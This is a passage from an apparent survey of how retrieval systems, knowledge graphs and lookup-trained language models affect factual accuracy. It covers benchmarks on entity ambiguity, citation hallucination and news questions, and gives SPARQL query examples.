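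A name with a famous owner is harder to handle because the retriever finds many matching pages. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) collected groups of entities that share a name, called AmbER sets, with questions that fit only one member of each group. "Abe Lincoln" is the name of a president and of a jazz trombonist, so a question about the instrument Abe Lincoln played should retrieve a page about the musician. Some retrievers were twice as likely to fetch a wrong document when the question was about the less popular entity. Entity linkers show the same bias towards famous namesakes, but retrieval involves no database entry, and the user may never find out which Lincoln the system looked up.

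Newer retrievers have not solved the problem by being larger. These are the results of Zhang and colleagues on PopQA, as the percentage of questions with the answer somewhere in the top ten passages:

| Retriever | Long-tail entities | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 66.9 | 88.7 |
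| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

The retrieval models NV-Embed and Gemma are built from large language models, yet on long-tail entities they do little better than Contriever and worse than keyword search. On the rarest entities in EntityQuestions, however, they do about as well as keyword search, with 48.4 percent for NV-Embed and 49.3 percent for Gemma, compared with 48.3 percent for the keyword method BM25.

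RPDR is Contriever with extra training on questions about rare entities. To choose these questions, Zhang and colleagues turned each candidate into a vector, then had a second model reconstruct the question from the vector alone. They kept the question if the reconstruction succeeded, because the vector must then have preserved the name. Training on these questions gave a score of 74.5 percent on long-tail entities, compared with 66.8 percent for randomly chosen questions. The gains were largest for names that are simple to write but easy to confuse, such as those of the popes John X and John XIX. Unusually spelled names remained difficult, and sending questions about them to BM25 instead improved the results further.

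The table probably overstates RPDR's performance somewhat, because RPDR was trained on questions made from Wikidata triples and templates much like PopQA's own, and Sciavolino and colleagues had already found that familiar question forms help. The measure is also lenient towards every retriever, since any passage containing the answer's wording counts as a success. If the answer is "politician", the passage could be about someone else.

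### Several people in the documents

When the retriever finds pages on everyone who shares a name, the model still has to keep them apart. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested this step alone by giving the model the right documents, so that no error could come from the search. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the entities that share a name. For each name, a program searched for two passages on similar topics about different entities, and a language model wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. Another program then searched for more entities with the same name and a different answer. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. When the researchers checked 100 by hand, 4 percent had wrong answers and 2 percent had a passage about more than one of the entities.

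One question asks for the state where Judge Day was born. The documents describe three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. Lee and colleagues sort the possible responses into five kinds:

| Kind | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| Complete | All three states, each with the full name of the judge |
| Partial | One or two of the states, each with the full name |
| Ambiguous | One state, with no indication of which judge |
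| Merged | Several states, without saying which judge belongs to which |
| No answer | None of the states |

The merged response is the worst, because it can present facts about two or three people as if they were about one person. An ambiguous response can be acceptable if nearly everyone who uses the name means the same person. The automatic scoring counts matching words, so it would accept a response that gave each judge the wrong state. However, the researchers read 600 responses and found no such case.

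When prompts included worked examples, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58 percent of the questions, and the much smaller Mistral-7B to 43 percent. Without the examples, the rates were about 20 and 10 percentage points lower. A good part of the problem was therefore that the models did not name everyone by default, which a few examples could change. Those models date from 2023, and current ones very likely do better. But users who ask about Judge Day seldom supply worked examples or know that the name could refer to three people.

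### Too little evidence

Retrieved pages can be about the right person and still lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved context as *sufficient* if it contains enough information to give a definite answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. A biography that covers the athlete's career but never mentions his schooling would be insufficient for the question about his education. Because the definition does not depend on knowing the right answer, a language model can apply it to new questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels 93 percent of the time.

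The large models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were mostly right when they had sufficient context, but otherwise they tended to answer, often wrongly, instead of abstaining. Even insufficient documents seemed to make Gemma, a smaller model, more likely to guess. It gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without documents and to 66.1 percent with insufficient ones.

Models fairly often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient, by combining a partial clue with information learned in training, so abstaining in every such case would be too strict. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent. The trade-off is the same as the one described earlier for closed-book questions, except that the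 decision to abstain uses slightly more information.

### When the document contradicts the model's memory

A retrieved document may also state clearly what the model "knows" to be false. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type. If a model has learned that Dante was born in Florence, and the passage now says Venice, a model that reads should answer "Venice". They measured the tendency to ignore the passage by the *memorisation ratio*

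M = o / (o + s)

where o is the number of times the model gives the original answer and s is the number of times it gives the substitute. A model that answers "Florence" 20 times and "Venice" 60 times has a ratio of 0.25. The question-answering models of that time often stuck to the original, and the larger ones did so more. Training on altered passages reduced the habit.

That experiment treats following the document as the right behaviour, which is reasonable when the document is newer than the training data but wrong when the document contains a mistake. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what happens when the document is wrong, using more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug dosages and sports records and altering the answer in the document by varying amounts. Leading models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60 percent of the time.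 They did this less often when the false value was wildly implausible, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer.

The two results are more compatible than they seem, because later models follow their prompts more closely. The main risk has therefore moved from failing to use good documents to relying on bad ones. No model can be right in general by always favoring the document or always favoring what it learned in training, so it has to estimate which is more likely to be current and correct.

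### Citations over several turns

Most of these tests use short questions with short answers. HalluHard, a benchmark from 2026, is closer to how people use a chatbot for research. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by two more questions from the user. The models must cite a source for each factual claim. In the first three fields, the evaluation samples five claims from each answer, searches the web for the cited sources, opens their full text, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. For coding, a judge model looks for invented packages and functions, and a single one makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

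The developers ran two of the leading models of late 2025 with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent:

| Field | GPT-5.2, thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
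| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons, sometimes by more than half. In the other two it rose by 2 to 3 points, which could be chance given the number of claims and responses checked.

For research questions, the developers also separated invented sources from real sources that do not support the claim. Opus 4.5 cited invented sources in 7.0 percent of cases with search, down from 38.6 percent without it. Unsupported claims remained common even with search, falling from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The developers think one cause is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they filled in a paper's details from a title and a summary. A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it, so these rates overstate the share of false statements.

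Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again later in the conversation, because the model's earlier text is part of its input at each turn. Later answers were worse than first ones in the three fields with citations but better in coding, perhaps because the coding questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

A separate test with 350 short questions compared obscure works of art and little-cited papers with invented ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. This is the pattern one would expect if slight familiarity with a name is enough to suppress the default refusal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model may therefore be least likely to search on the questions where it most needs to, because the name is familiar.

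### Questions about the day's news

News leaves a model little choice but to search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with their own web search on events from the same day. Over 14 days in February 2026, a program collected articles from six regional BBC services, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 2,100 questions about details in them, each with five possible answers. For four of the chatbots, the researchers also altered some of the English-language questions so that they contained a false premise:

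| Chatbot | Right, ordinary questions (%) | Right, false premise (%) | Noticed the false premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | ≈ 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | – | – |

The accuracies in the first column are impressive for events a few hours old, but the chatbots had the help of multiple-choice options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. With search switched off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions was 51 to 61 percent, well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing. A model can often infer a new development in a story from older coverage in its training data.

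Three language models classified the 1,497 errors. In 38.8 percent, the chatbot had found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7 percent it had found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, one question from a Hindi article asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The article gave 7 percent, but the chatbots repeated the 10 to 12 percent found on English-language maritime sites. Such an answer is wrong only by comparison with the article, so the 32.7 percent partly measures disagreement between sources. Still, such answers don't help a reader who wants to know what was reported that day.

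Every chatbot was least accurate on Hindi questions. Overall accuracy was 79 percent for Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other five services. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including Hindi outlets. Sending all the queries from servers in the United States may have made this worse. The Hindi service also covers more local stories, which were harder in every language, but the gap remained when the researchers compared articles on the same subject.

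Attributing a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place caused only 4.5 percent of the errors, or about one in 190 of all answers. That is reassuring, though few people in the news share a name with someone equally relevant. Another 8.2 percent of the errors, and 21 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's, occurred because the model used what it had learned in training instead of the retrieved text. How often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them in almost every answer and came fifth.

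The questions with false premises are closer to the confusions between entities found elsewhere in this subject. One was about the percentage of a policy programme that the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave the figure as 53 percent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The options included 53 percent, but the answer counted as correct was the sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". A chatbot that matches the number to the topic chooses 53 percent and attributes it to the wrong organisation.

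The scoring is harsh on a chatbot that points out the mistake and then picks 53 percent as the figure the user probably wanted, which may explain part of the gap between Claude's 78 percent for noticing and 46 percent for accuracy. It doesn't explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. The results show that a chatbot can search, find the right article and still attach its facts to whichever name the user supplied. They don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter this error, because the test used only 100 questions per chatbot, all written to mislead.

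## Querying knowledge graphs at answer time

A fact from a knowledge graph is harder to attach to the wrong name than one from a news article, because each triple identifies its subject explicitly. A model that queries a graph gets exact records back, but it can still go wrong if it queries the wrong entry or if the graph lacks the fact.

### From question to query

Take the question "In which city was the director of the film *Mother* born?" Answering it takes two steps, from the film to the director and from the director to a city. These triples from a small graph are enough to answer it, but they include two films called *Mother*:

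| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Mother [2009 film] | director | Bong Joon-ho |
| Parasite | director | Bong Joon-ho |
| Bong Joon-ho | place of birth | Daegu |
| Mother [1926 film] | director | Vsevolod Pudovkin |
| Vsevolod Pudovkin | place of birth | Penza |

A system that writes formal queries works like this:

1. It links "Mother" to an entry, here Wikidata's Q483761, the 2009 film.
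2. It maps the wording to relations. "Director" becomes P57, and "born" with a city becomes P19, place of birth.
3. It writes a query.
4. The database runs the query and returns every match.
5. The model turns the result into a sentence.

The usual query language for Wikidata is SPARQL:

```
SELECT ?city ?cityLabel WHERE {
  wd:Q483761 wdt:P57 ?director .
  ?director wdt:P19 ?city .
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
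}
```

Words with a question mark are variables for the database to fill in. The prefix "wd:" marks an entity and "wdt:" a relation.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Return the city's identifier and name for every match of the pattern in braces. |
| 2 | Find a triple with the 2009 film as subject and "director" as relation, and call its object ?director. |
| 3 | Find a triple with that person as subject and "place of birth" as relation, and call its object ?city. |
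| 4 | Look up the English name of each result. |
| 5 | End the pattern. |

Because ?director appears in both triples, it has to match the same person in each. Connecting records through a shared value is called a *join*.

If the linker picks Pudovkin's 1926 silent film instead, only the identifier in line 2 changes. The query runs without an error and returns Penza, Pudovkin's birthplace, which is the wrong answer for someone who meant Bong's film. The result gives no sign of the mistake, but a system can expose it by also returning the director's name and the film's year, so that the answer reads "Vsevolod Pudovkin, who directed the 1926 film, was born in Penza."

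Models should also look identifiers up instead of writing them from memory. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, found that systems did hardly any better with the official identifiers of Freebase, Google's former public knowledge graph, than with random numbers. Plain-text names helped a great deal. In a clinical study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, none of a model's queries returned anything when it made up entry names. Once a search program supplied the real names and the prompt included examples of the direction of relations, 82 percent did.

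### Three ways to use a graph

A formal query returns every match and shows exactly which triples produced the answer, but a single gap in the graph can make it fail. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the majority party in the country where Canberra is located. A model wrote a sensible query, but the graph had no "majority party" relation, so the result was empty.

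Think-on-Graph lets the model explore the graph one step at a time. In one example, a program lists all the relations attached to Canberra, and the model keeps the three most promising: "capital of", "country" and "territory". The program follows them to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and the model again keeps the best results. It then judges whether it has enough to answer. If not, another round starts from the new entities. The search reaches the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model supplies his party from what it learned in training.

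With N paths and D rounds, the method needs at most

2ND + D + 1

calls to the model. Each round takes up to N calls to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to judge the evidence, and the answer takes one more. With three paths and three rounds, as in the experiments, that makes 22 calls for one question. Without any training, the method raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 20 to 54 percent on a set of one-step questions and from 29 to 69 percent on GrailQA, a set that includes multi-step ones. A system trained for the one-step questions scored 86 percent.

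This flexibility weakens the answer's grounding in evidence. The model drew Albanese's party from its weights, where the information could have been out of date, and if it finds too little in three rounds, it answers entirely from memory. Users can tell which parts of an answer the graph supports only if the system displays them separately.

The simplest design retrieves the triples around an entity, writes them out as text and pastes them into the prompt. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared this with step-by-step exploration of the graph on 1,050 questions, using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both. Pasted triples gave an F1 score of 85.3, compared with 81.7 for the best of the three exploring systems and 79.5 for Think-on-Graph. However, every question came with a small graph that already contained the supporting facts, so the systems did not have to find a few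 relevant triples among millions, which is the problem exploration is meant to solve.

Pasted text is also a poor way to get complete lists. Four models averaged 90.8 on questions with one right answer but 54.5 on questions with several. A formal query, by contrast, returns 50 matches as reliably as one.

People sometimes use the name *GraphRAG* for all of these designs, but the method that Microsoft researchers published under that name in 2024 builds a new graph from a collection of documents. A language model reads the documents and extracts entities and relations. A program assembles these into the graph and groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community. The summaries help with broad questions, such as which themes run through a thousand reports. But the graph contains only what the documents state and the model extracted correctly,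 and its entities have no curated identifiers. If the program merges entities by spelling, it treats the three Jordans as one entity. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, add that such a system can retrieve a relevant community and still reverse a relation within it.

### Public services in 2026

Two large public graphs now have interfaces made for language models. Both interfaces use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

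Wikidata has about 119 million entries, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025). In October 2025 the association, which develops Wikidata's software, opened a database that can be searched by meaning as well as by keyword. At launch it supported English, French and Arabic. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported that the team had converted 30 million entries, about a quarter of the total, into vectors, so a search by meaning could not reach the rest. The PyPI page *Wikidata MCP* describes a hosted server through which models can search and query Wikidata. Its search tool returns identifiers with names and descriptions, which a model needs to distinguish entries that share a name, such as *Mother*.

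The query service behind these tools is being rebuilt. Its database software, Blazegraph, no longer has active maintainers and cannot keep up with Wikidata's growth. The operators therefore moved scholarly articles into a separate graph. They switched off the old service for the undivided graph on 20 January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, their public task tracker. A query that connects a paper to its author's birthplace now has to combine results from two services. According to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by Wikipedia editors, the query service should move to a new engine by summer 2027.

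Google's Data Commons links public statistical datasets on economics, health, demographics and the environment in one graph (SiliconANGLE, *Google debuts Data Commons MCP Server*, 2025). Developers first had to run its MCP server on their own machines, which ruled it out in high-security environments, according to Moscoe's *Access public data insights faster* (2026). Google has hosted the server for free since February 2026. Users need a key, and organisations with their own private version of Data Commons still have to run their own server (Data Commons, 2026).

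Both projects present their services as a way to reduce hallucinations. That is plausible for questions the graphs cover, but Wikimedia Deutschland's announcement gives no measurements.

### When a triple is missing

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, measured how much gaps matter by deleting triples from Freebase. They tested three systems. RoG uses a model trained to write a chain of relations, which a program then follows through the graph. Think-on-Graph explores step by step, and G-Retriever fetches a subgraph. In one condition, the researchers deleted a random fifth of all triples. In another, they found the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer, and removed one triple from one of them. The table shows the average percentage of the right answers that each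 system gave on WebQSP, a set of questions made for Freebase:

| System | Complete graph | Random fifth deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

A damaged graph was still much better than none. Deleting triples at random did little harm because most of them were irrelevant to the questions. Removing a single relevant triple lowered scores by 4 to 11 percentage points, even though other paths to the answer often remained.

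Deleting a triple may make a question unanswerable, so the experiment can't show whether the systems reasoned badly or lacked the facts they needed. The 2026 study by the same group addressed this with a benchmark called BRINK. A program searched each graph for rules such as "a child of X's parent is X's sibling", and the researchers then deleted only triples that such a rule could restore. If the triple stating that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother is deleted, a system can still find that Justin's parent is Jeremy Bieber and that Jeremy has a child called Jaxon.

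Accuracy fell steeply when the knowledge graph was incomplete. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that on BRINK's Wikidata questions, the F1 score of StructGPT, a system without special training, fell from 0.81 on the complete graph to 0.40 on the incomplete one. The paper's own method fell from 0.71 to 0.52. RoG and another trained system started just below 0.8 and scored at least 0.62 on the incomplete graph.

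But some of the expected inferences are weak. Zhou and colleagues accepted rules whose conclusions held in as few as 30 percent of cases in the graph. In one example, a system should infer that the Lumia 610 phone belongs to a product series because its successor does, which is a reasonable guess but not a deduction. GPT-4o answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly when given the relevant facts and the rule, so the questions are answerable by a model that has the rule, though the tested systems did not have it.

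The untrained systems in these tests also ran on GPT-3.5, and current models would probably draw the inferences better. The improvement might be limited, though, because in about 70 percent of the failures the system had not retrieved any path that supported the answer.

The position of a gap also matters. When Wang, Dong and colleagues removed up to 30 percent of the triples supporting each question, starting with those closest to the answer, the scores of all 13 systems fell by 10 to 21 points. Removing triples around the entity named in the question did much less harm and sometimes helped, presumably because it removed distractions. Among the models that received pasted triples, the losses were largest for questions with small supporting graphs. Gaps may therefore do the most harm to answers about obscure entities, which tend to have few triples.

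### Two worlds with the same evidence

A system that rejects every inference the graph does not support blocks invented facts, but it also blocks true ones that nobody has recorded. Li and Song prove that no rule based only on the available evidence can avoid both accepting invented facts and rejecting true ones.

Their example is the question of when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The graph records that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants, but the triple about their latest championship is missing. The model proposes 2014. The proof compares two possible worlds:

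- In world A, the Giants' latest title was in 2014, and the graph happens to lack the triple.
- In world B, it was in some other year, and the graph lacks that triple.

The system receives the same question, triples and proposal in both worlds, so a deterministic rule has to make the same decision in both. Either decision is wrong in one of them, because the inference of 2014 is true in world A and false in world B. Randomizing the decision does not help, because a rule that accepts with a probability of 0.7 does so in both worlds. A better search algorithm does not help either if the evidence stays the same.

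The argument shows that no rule is always right, but a rule could still be wrong only rarely. It also applies only when the evidence leaves the question open. If a company's payroll database is complete by definition, a missing name shows that the person is not on the payroll. New evidence, such as a retrieved document, can also show which of the two worlds is the real one.

A rule that requires a complete path of triples to support an answer rejects more correct answers as questions need more steps. If a system finds each required triple with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds the whole path for 81 percent of two-step questions and 66 percent of four-step ones. In the remaining cases, the rule rejects the correct answer unless another path supports it.

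Li and Song suggest making unsupported answers less probable instead of impossible:

p(answer | evidence) ∝ p(answer) · e^(−λE)

Here p(answer) is the model's original probability, E is a penalty for a poor fit with the graph, and λ determines how much the graph counts. Suppose the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.7 and 2012 a probability of 0.3. The graph is old and records only the Giants' 2012 title, so E is 0 for 2012 and 1 for 2014. A strict rule leaves only 2012. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26 for 2014 and 0.3 for 2012, which gives probabilities of 46 and 54 percent. The system still slightly prefers the wrong year, but such a close result is a good reason to search again or abstain. (The method is purely theoretical, and Li and Song did not test it on a model.)

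### Does a graph add anything to what the model knows?

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested whether a medical knowledge graph improves answers to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used four OpenAI models and PrimeKG, a public graph of diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms. In one condition, a program added triples related to the question to the prompt. In another, GPT-4.1 linked the entities, wrote queries and corrected failed ones up to twice. The model under test then received the results.

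They then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have seen in training, and repeated the test with four-option questions about it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, pasted triples | MedQA, queries | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
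| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

On MedQA, the graph made no difference beyond chance. On the invented facts, it raised models' scores from the level of guessing to near perfect. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts that a model did not learn in training and cannot infer. The second condition matters because drug names can reveal their uses. The models identified the uses of 13 drugs newly approved in 2026 about 84 percent of the time without help, since an ending like "-penem" indicates an antibiotic. They almost always failed on pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint of the rare blood cancer it treats.

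The conclusion is too broad for the evidence. MedQA questions typically describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment decision, so a graph may fail to help because the reasoning is difficult, even where the model lacks some facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also ran a test of simple lookup questions, 24 of them about textbook facts. The models answered all 24 correctly without the graph, so it could not have improved their score on those questions.

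The study did not test long-tail facts, which fall between textbook facts and invented ones. Calderon and colleagues showed that even strong models often fail to recall long-tail facts they have stored. The Freebase results suggest that a graph can help with such facts. All three systems did much better with the graph than without it, even though the questions were about public facts, most of which also appear in web text. The systems used older and smaller models, so the benefit is probably lower today, but a graph should still help with facts that a model has seen and cannot recall.

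The near-perfect scores on invented facts don't transfer directly to a hospital either, because the invented graph was complete and its names were unambiguous, whereas hospital records contain abbreviations, shared names and gaps. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru say that a test on a private clinical graph is still to come. They work for samyama.ai, the company that makes the database they tested, though the MedQA result does little to promote it.

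The comparison with plain text is perhaps the most useful result for a developer. The test used 80 questions about 40 invented facts placed in documents. Models that received the right passage answered all 80 correctly, and so did a system that first extracted the facts into a graph. The accuracy therefore came from access to the fact, and the format made no difference to it. The graph system needed half as many model calls, because it could answer repeat questions about an entity without a model.

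### Graph or documents

For a single fact that one page states clearly, a document therefore works as well as a graph. Graphs have an advantage when an answer depends on many records. Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, asked a chatbot with web search for European Fellows of the ACM, a computing society. It gave five correct names and could not add any when pressed for a complete list, although the society's website listed 201. (A model that read the whole list could have answered from that one page. For many questions, such as which musicians have covered Bob Dylan, no such page exists.)

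A graph query can also count and calculate. This one counts the entries that name Bong Joon-ho as director:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?film) AS ?number) WHERE {
  ?film wdt:P57 wd:Q495980 .
}
```

To count films from documents, a model would have to find every film, recognise alternative titles and add them up correctly. Joining facts is also difficult, because the director's name may be on one page and the birthplace on another. A database can store an exact value, such as a city's population in a given year, with its date and source, while web pages often repeat old figures without a date.

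The result is only as complete as the graph. The query above counts entries, so it misses films that have no entry and includes short films, which a user may not have meant to count. Hogan and colleagues, one of whom founded Wikidata, describe the coverage of knowledge graphs as patchy. Even the largest graphs contain only a tiny fraction of the information in web text, and updates on obscure subjects can lag behind the news.

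Documents are also better for anything that does not fit into a triple. A graph can record that a minister resigned on a certain date, but the reasons, the minister's denial and the doubts about both need sentences. So do the answers to most questions that begin with "why" or "how". Many systems could use both, querying the graph for the structured part of a question and searching documents for the rest. If the query returns nothing, the system should search documents for that part too, since an empty result usually doesn't show that the fact is false.

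## Training models to look facts up instead of memorising them

A model that queries a graph or reads documents still has its own version of many facts in its weights. It may fall back on that version when a search fails, and correcting the graph leaves the weights unchanged. Several groups have therefore tried to keep facts out of the weights by changing what a model has to predict during pre-training.

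### Lookups in the training text

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called a *limited memory language model*, or LMLM. The aim is to let a model's owner control which facts the model can use. A restaurant chain, for example, doesn't need its customer service assistant to answer questions about prescription medicine.

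The method starts with GPT-4o marking up a small sample of training passages by inserting a database lookup before each fact. Because GPT-4o could see the whole passage, it inserted some lookups that a model reading from left to right could not have anticipated. The researchers filtered these out by discarding the 10% of lookups that another model predicted worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to add such lookups and ran it over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts it extracted became the database, which holds 54.6 million triples about 9.5 million entities.

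Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." After annotation it reads roughly like this, with the lookup in braces:

Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, once as the value from the database and once as the original text. Only some of the tokens count in the loss:

| Part of the annotated sentence | Counts in the loss? | What the model can learn from it |
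|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
| Marker that opens the lookup | Yes | When to look something up |
| "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", with a separator | Yes | What to ask for |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes | When the query is complete |
| "August 15, 1769" from the database | No | – |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No | – |
| "August 15, 1769." from the original text | Yes | To use the value it has just received |

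In symbols, the loss is the usual one with a switch mₜ for each token:

L = −∑ₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The switch is 0 for the returned value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else.

The second copy of the date does count, which might seem to defeat the purpose. But the model can copy it from the value a few tokens earlier. In the example about Jordan's capital, "Amman" had a probability of 0.25 and added 1.39 to the loss. If "Amman" has just come back from a lookup, a model that has learned to copy might give it 0.99, which adds only 0.01. Training then has almost no error left to correct by storing the fact. (Facts that the annotation missed still count in full, so the model can memorise those in the ordinary way.)

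When the trained model generates text, it produces a lookup wherever it predicts one, and a program searches the database. The program compares the query with the stored entries as vectors, so "Birthday" can match "Birth Date". If no entry is similar enough, the program returns "unknown".

This is closer to a knowledge graph than to a collection of documents, but it lacks a graph's identifiers. It lists entities by their names as they appear in text, and it has 8.5 million different relation names. A lookup for Michael Jordan's education therefore could not reliably distinguish the athlete from the computer scientist.

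### A small model with a large database

Zhao and colleagues trained each LMLM alongside a twin that had the same design and the same Wikipedia text but no lookups. The table compares the largest pair with two ordinary Llama models. FActScore is the share of the claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx is a set of unfinished factual sentences, and the PopQA questions are about rare entities. All scores are percentages:

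| Model | Parameters | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without lookups | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| LMLM, database switched off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

With the database, the LMLM more than doubled its twin's FActScore and came close to a model 18 times its size. Its lead was largest on rare entities, where it beat even the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 21 points. That makes sense, because one mention is enough to put a fact in the database, whereas storing it in the weights takes many.

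The comparison with the Llama models somewhat favours the LMLM, which had trained only on Wikipedia, the source of the T-REx sentences. The researchers also helped it with when to look facts up, by forcing a lookup at the blank in T-REx sentences and raising the probability of the lookup markers when it wrote biographies.

The T-REx gain also depends on the scoring, which accepts the right word anywhere among the first five. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), also gives a stricter score that requires the first token to be right. On that measure the 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 34.6 and its twin 34.5, though the other three LMLMs beat their twins by 4 to 5 points.

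A fairer rival is a small model that can read documents. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the four best-matching Wikipedia passages for each prompt and compared it with an LMLM of the same size, about 355 million parameters:

| Model | FActScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 with retrieved passages (RAG) | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

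RAG scored much higher on T-REx, probably because a search of Wikipedia can find the exact sentence that the test has cut short. The LMLM scored higher on the other two tests. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the lookups, because OpenAI's GPT-2 had different training data. The 2025 version also notes that small models often make poor use of retrieved text.

### A vector in place of a written query

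Triples limit what such a database can hold, and a written query can fail because of its wording. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) avoids both problems. Its store contains short spans of text instead of triples, each linked to the document it came from. The model produces a single marker instead of a written query, and a program searches the store using the model's internal vector at that marker. The best-matching span goes into the text, and the model continues from there.

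To train this, the researchers needed text with the facts marked and a question for each fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and two smaller models learned to do the rest. In an article on Napoleon, they might mark "August 15, 1769" and add the question "When was Napoleon born?" The loss has two parts:

L = L_text + λ L_match, with λ = 0.25

L_text is the usual loss with the marked facts left out. L_match trains the search. For each fact i in a batch of B, let fᵢ be the model's vector at the marker in the document and qᵢ its vector at the end of the question:

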